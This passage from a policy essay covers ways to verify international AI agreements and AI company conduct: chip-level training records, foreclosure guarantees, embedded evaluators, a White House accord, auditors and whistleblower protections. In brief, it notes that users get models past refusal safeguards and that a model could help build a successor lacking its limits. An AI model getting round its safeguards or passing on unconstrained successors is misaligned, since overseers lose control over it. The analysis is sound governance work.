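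Engineers are trying to reduce how much inspectors need to see. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would later have to show a training history that matched the records, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to check. They would learn whether the run broke the rules while seeing much less of the developer's work.

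*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways for states to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several of these at once. But many of the devices haven't yet been built or thoroughly tested, and each side would have to believe that the other hadn't tampered with them.

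Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems too strong for a limit on the size of training runs, because inspectors could verify compliance from numbers and small samples. It seems more justified for a ban on military uses, because inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do, and no government is likely to show that to its rivals.

### Removing the option

Patell and Guest's *foreclosure guarantees* are meant to make intentions matter less by making it extremely difficult or impossible for the United States to dominate a rival. In Singer's terms, they reduce capability without changing intent.

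Patell and Guest describe two versions. In the first, the United States would build AI systems that lack certain abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons. In the second, its systems would have these abilities but refuse to use them to threaten another country's survival, even if the president asked.

A guarantee wouldn't have to be perfect to help. Suppose a rival will accept at most a 10% chance of being attacked, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States would attack if it could. The rival would need to believe the guarantee is at least 75% likely to hold, because 40% of the remaining 25% is 10%. If other signals lowered the 40% to 20%, a guarantee that was 50% likely to hold would be enough.

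Even 50% may be hard to reach. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The United States would therefore have to show that a model was safe when inspectors examined it and that nobody had changed it since. One proposal is to build controls into the chips, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

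Controlling the models might not be enough either. A model that never designs a weapon could still make discoveries in physics or biology that people turn into one. Blocking all such research would mean giving up many of the benefits of AI. A model could also help to build a successor without the same limits, so those limits would have to carry over from each generation to the next. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for making an AI system's goals permanent would make mistakes harder to correct, and that someone could use it to lock in much worse principles than respect for other countries.

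They also suggest the more modest measure of writing respect for national sovereignty into the specifications that American developers train their models to follow. The United States has already accepted this principle in the UN Charter. Developers could easily remove the text later, so including it would be a signal rather than a guarantee. A law that made the text harder to remove would strengthen the signal.

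### Outsiders inside the company

A government that wants to know about an AI company has easier options than these, because it can require access to the company's staff and documents. Some companies have offered access voluntarily.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations who assess a company's work from within. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could get more direct information than any system card provides, because they could see test results before the company decides which ones to publish and notice when a manager ignores a warning.

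An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, or whom the company can dismiss, will find it hard to report bad news. Managers can also hold sensitive discussions in meetings the evaluator isn't invited to. A regulator should therefore ask who appoints the evaluators, which internal messages they can read, and what happens if they object to a release. It should also ask whether they can check that the company has fixed the problems they find. METR and Redwood hadn't checked this at OpenAI.

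On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on what he calls super intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October Gizmodo reported that he had chosen Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

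Signing the accord is weak evidence of a company's aims, because any company would have been embarrassed to refuse when the president and its main competitors were taking part. The choice of auditor will be more informative. An auditor that depends on a client for other work has a reason to be lenient. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. An auditor that checks a company only against the company's own rules also can't say whether those rules are strict enough. The best sign that the accord works would be an auditor's published finding that a company had broken a rule, followed by a costly correction.

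Auditors and evaluators see what a company arranges for them to see, but employees may know more, such as that managers rewrote a test after a model failed it or that a promised budget never arrived. SB 53, a California law adopted in 2025, forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

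The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer on a product team who happened to see an alarming message would have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. An executive's private intention to abandon a safety promise may not be illegal. Employees also see only part of a company and may have grievances of their own, so a regulator should treat a report as a reason to ask for documents. Legal protection also makes silence more informative. If hundreds of employees would know that a company was ignoring its own rules and could safely report it, but none do, that is some evidence that the company is following them.
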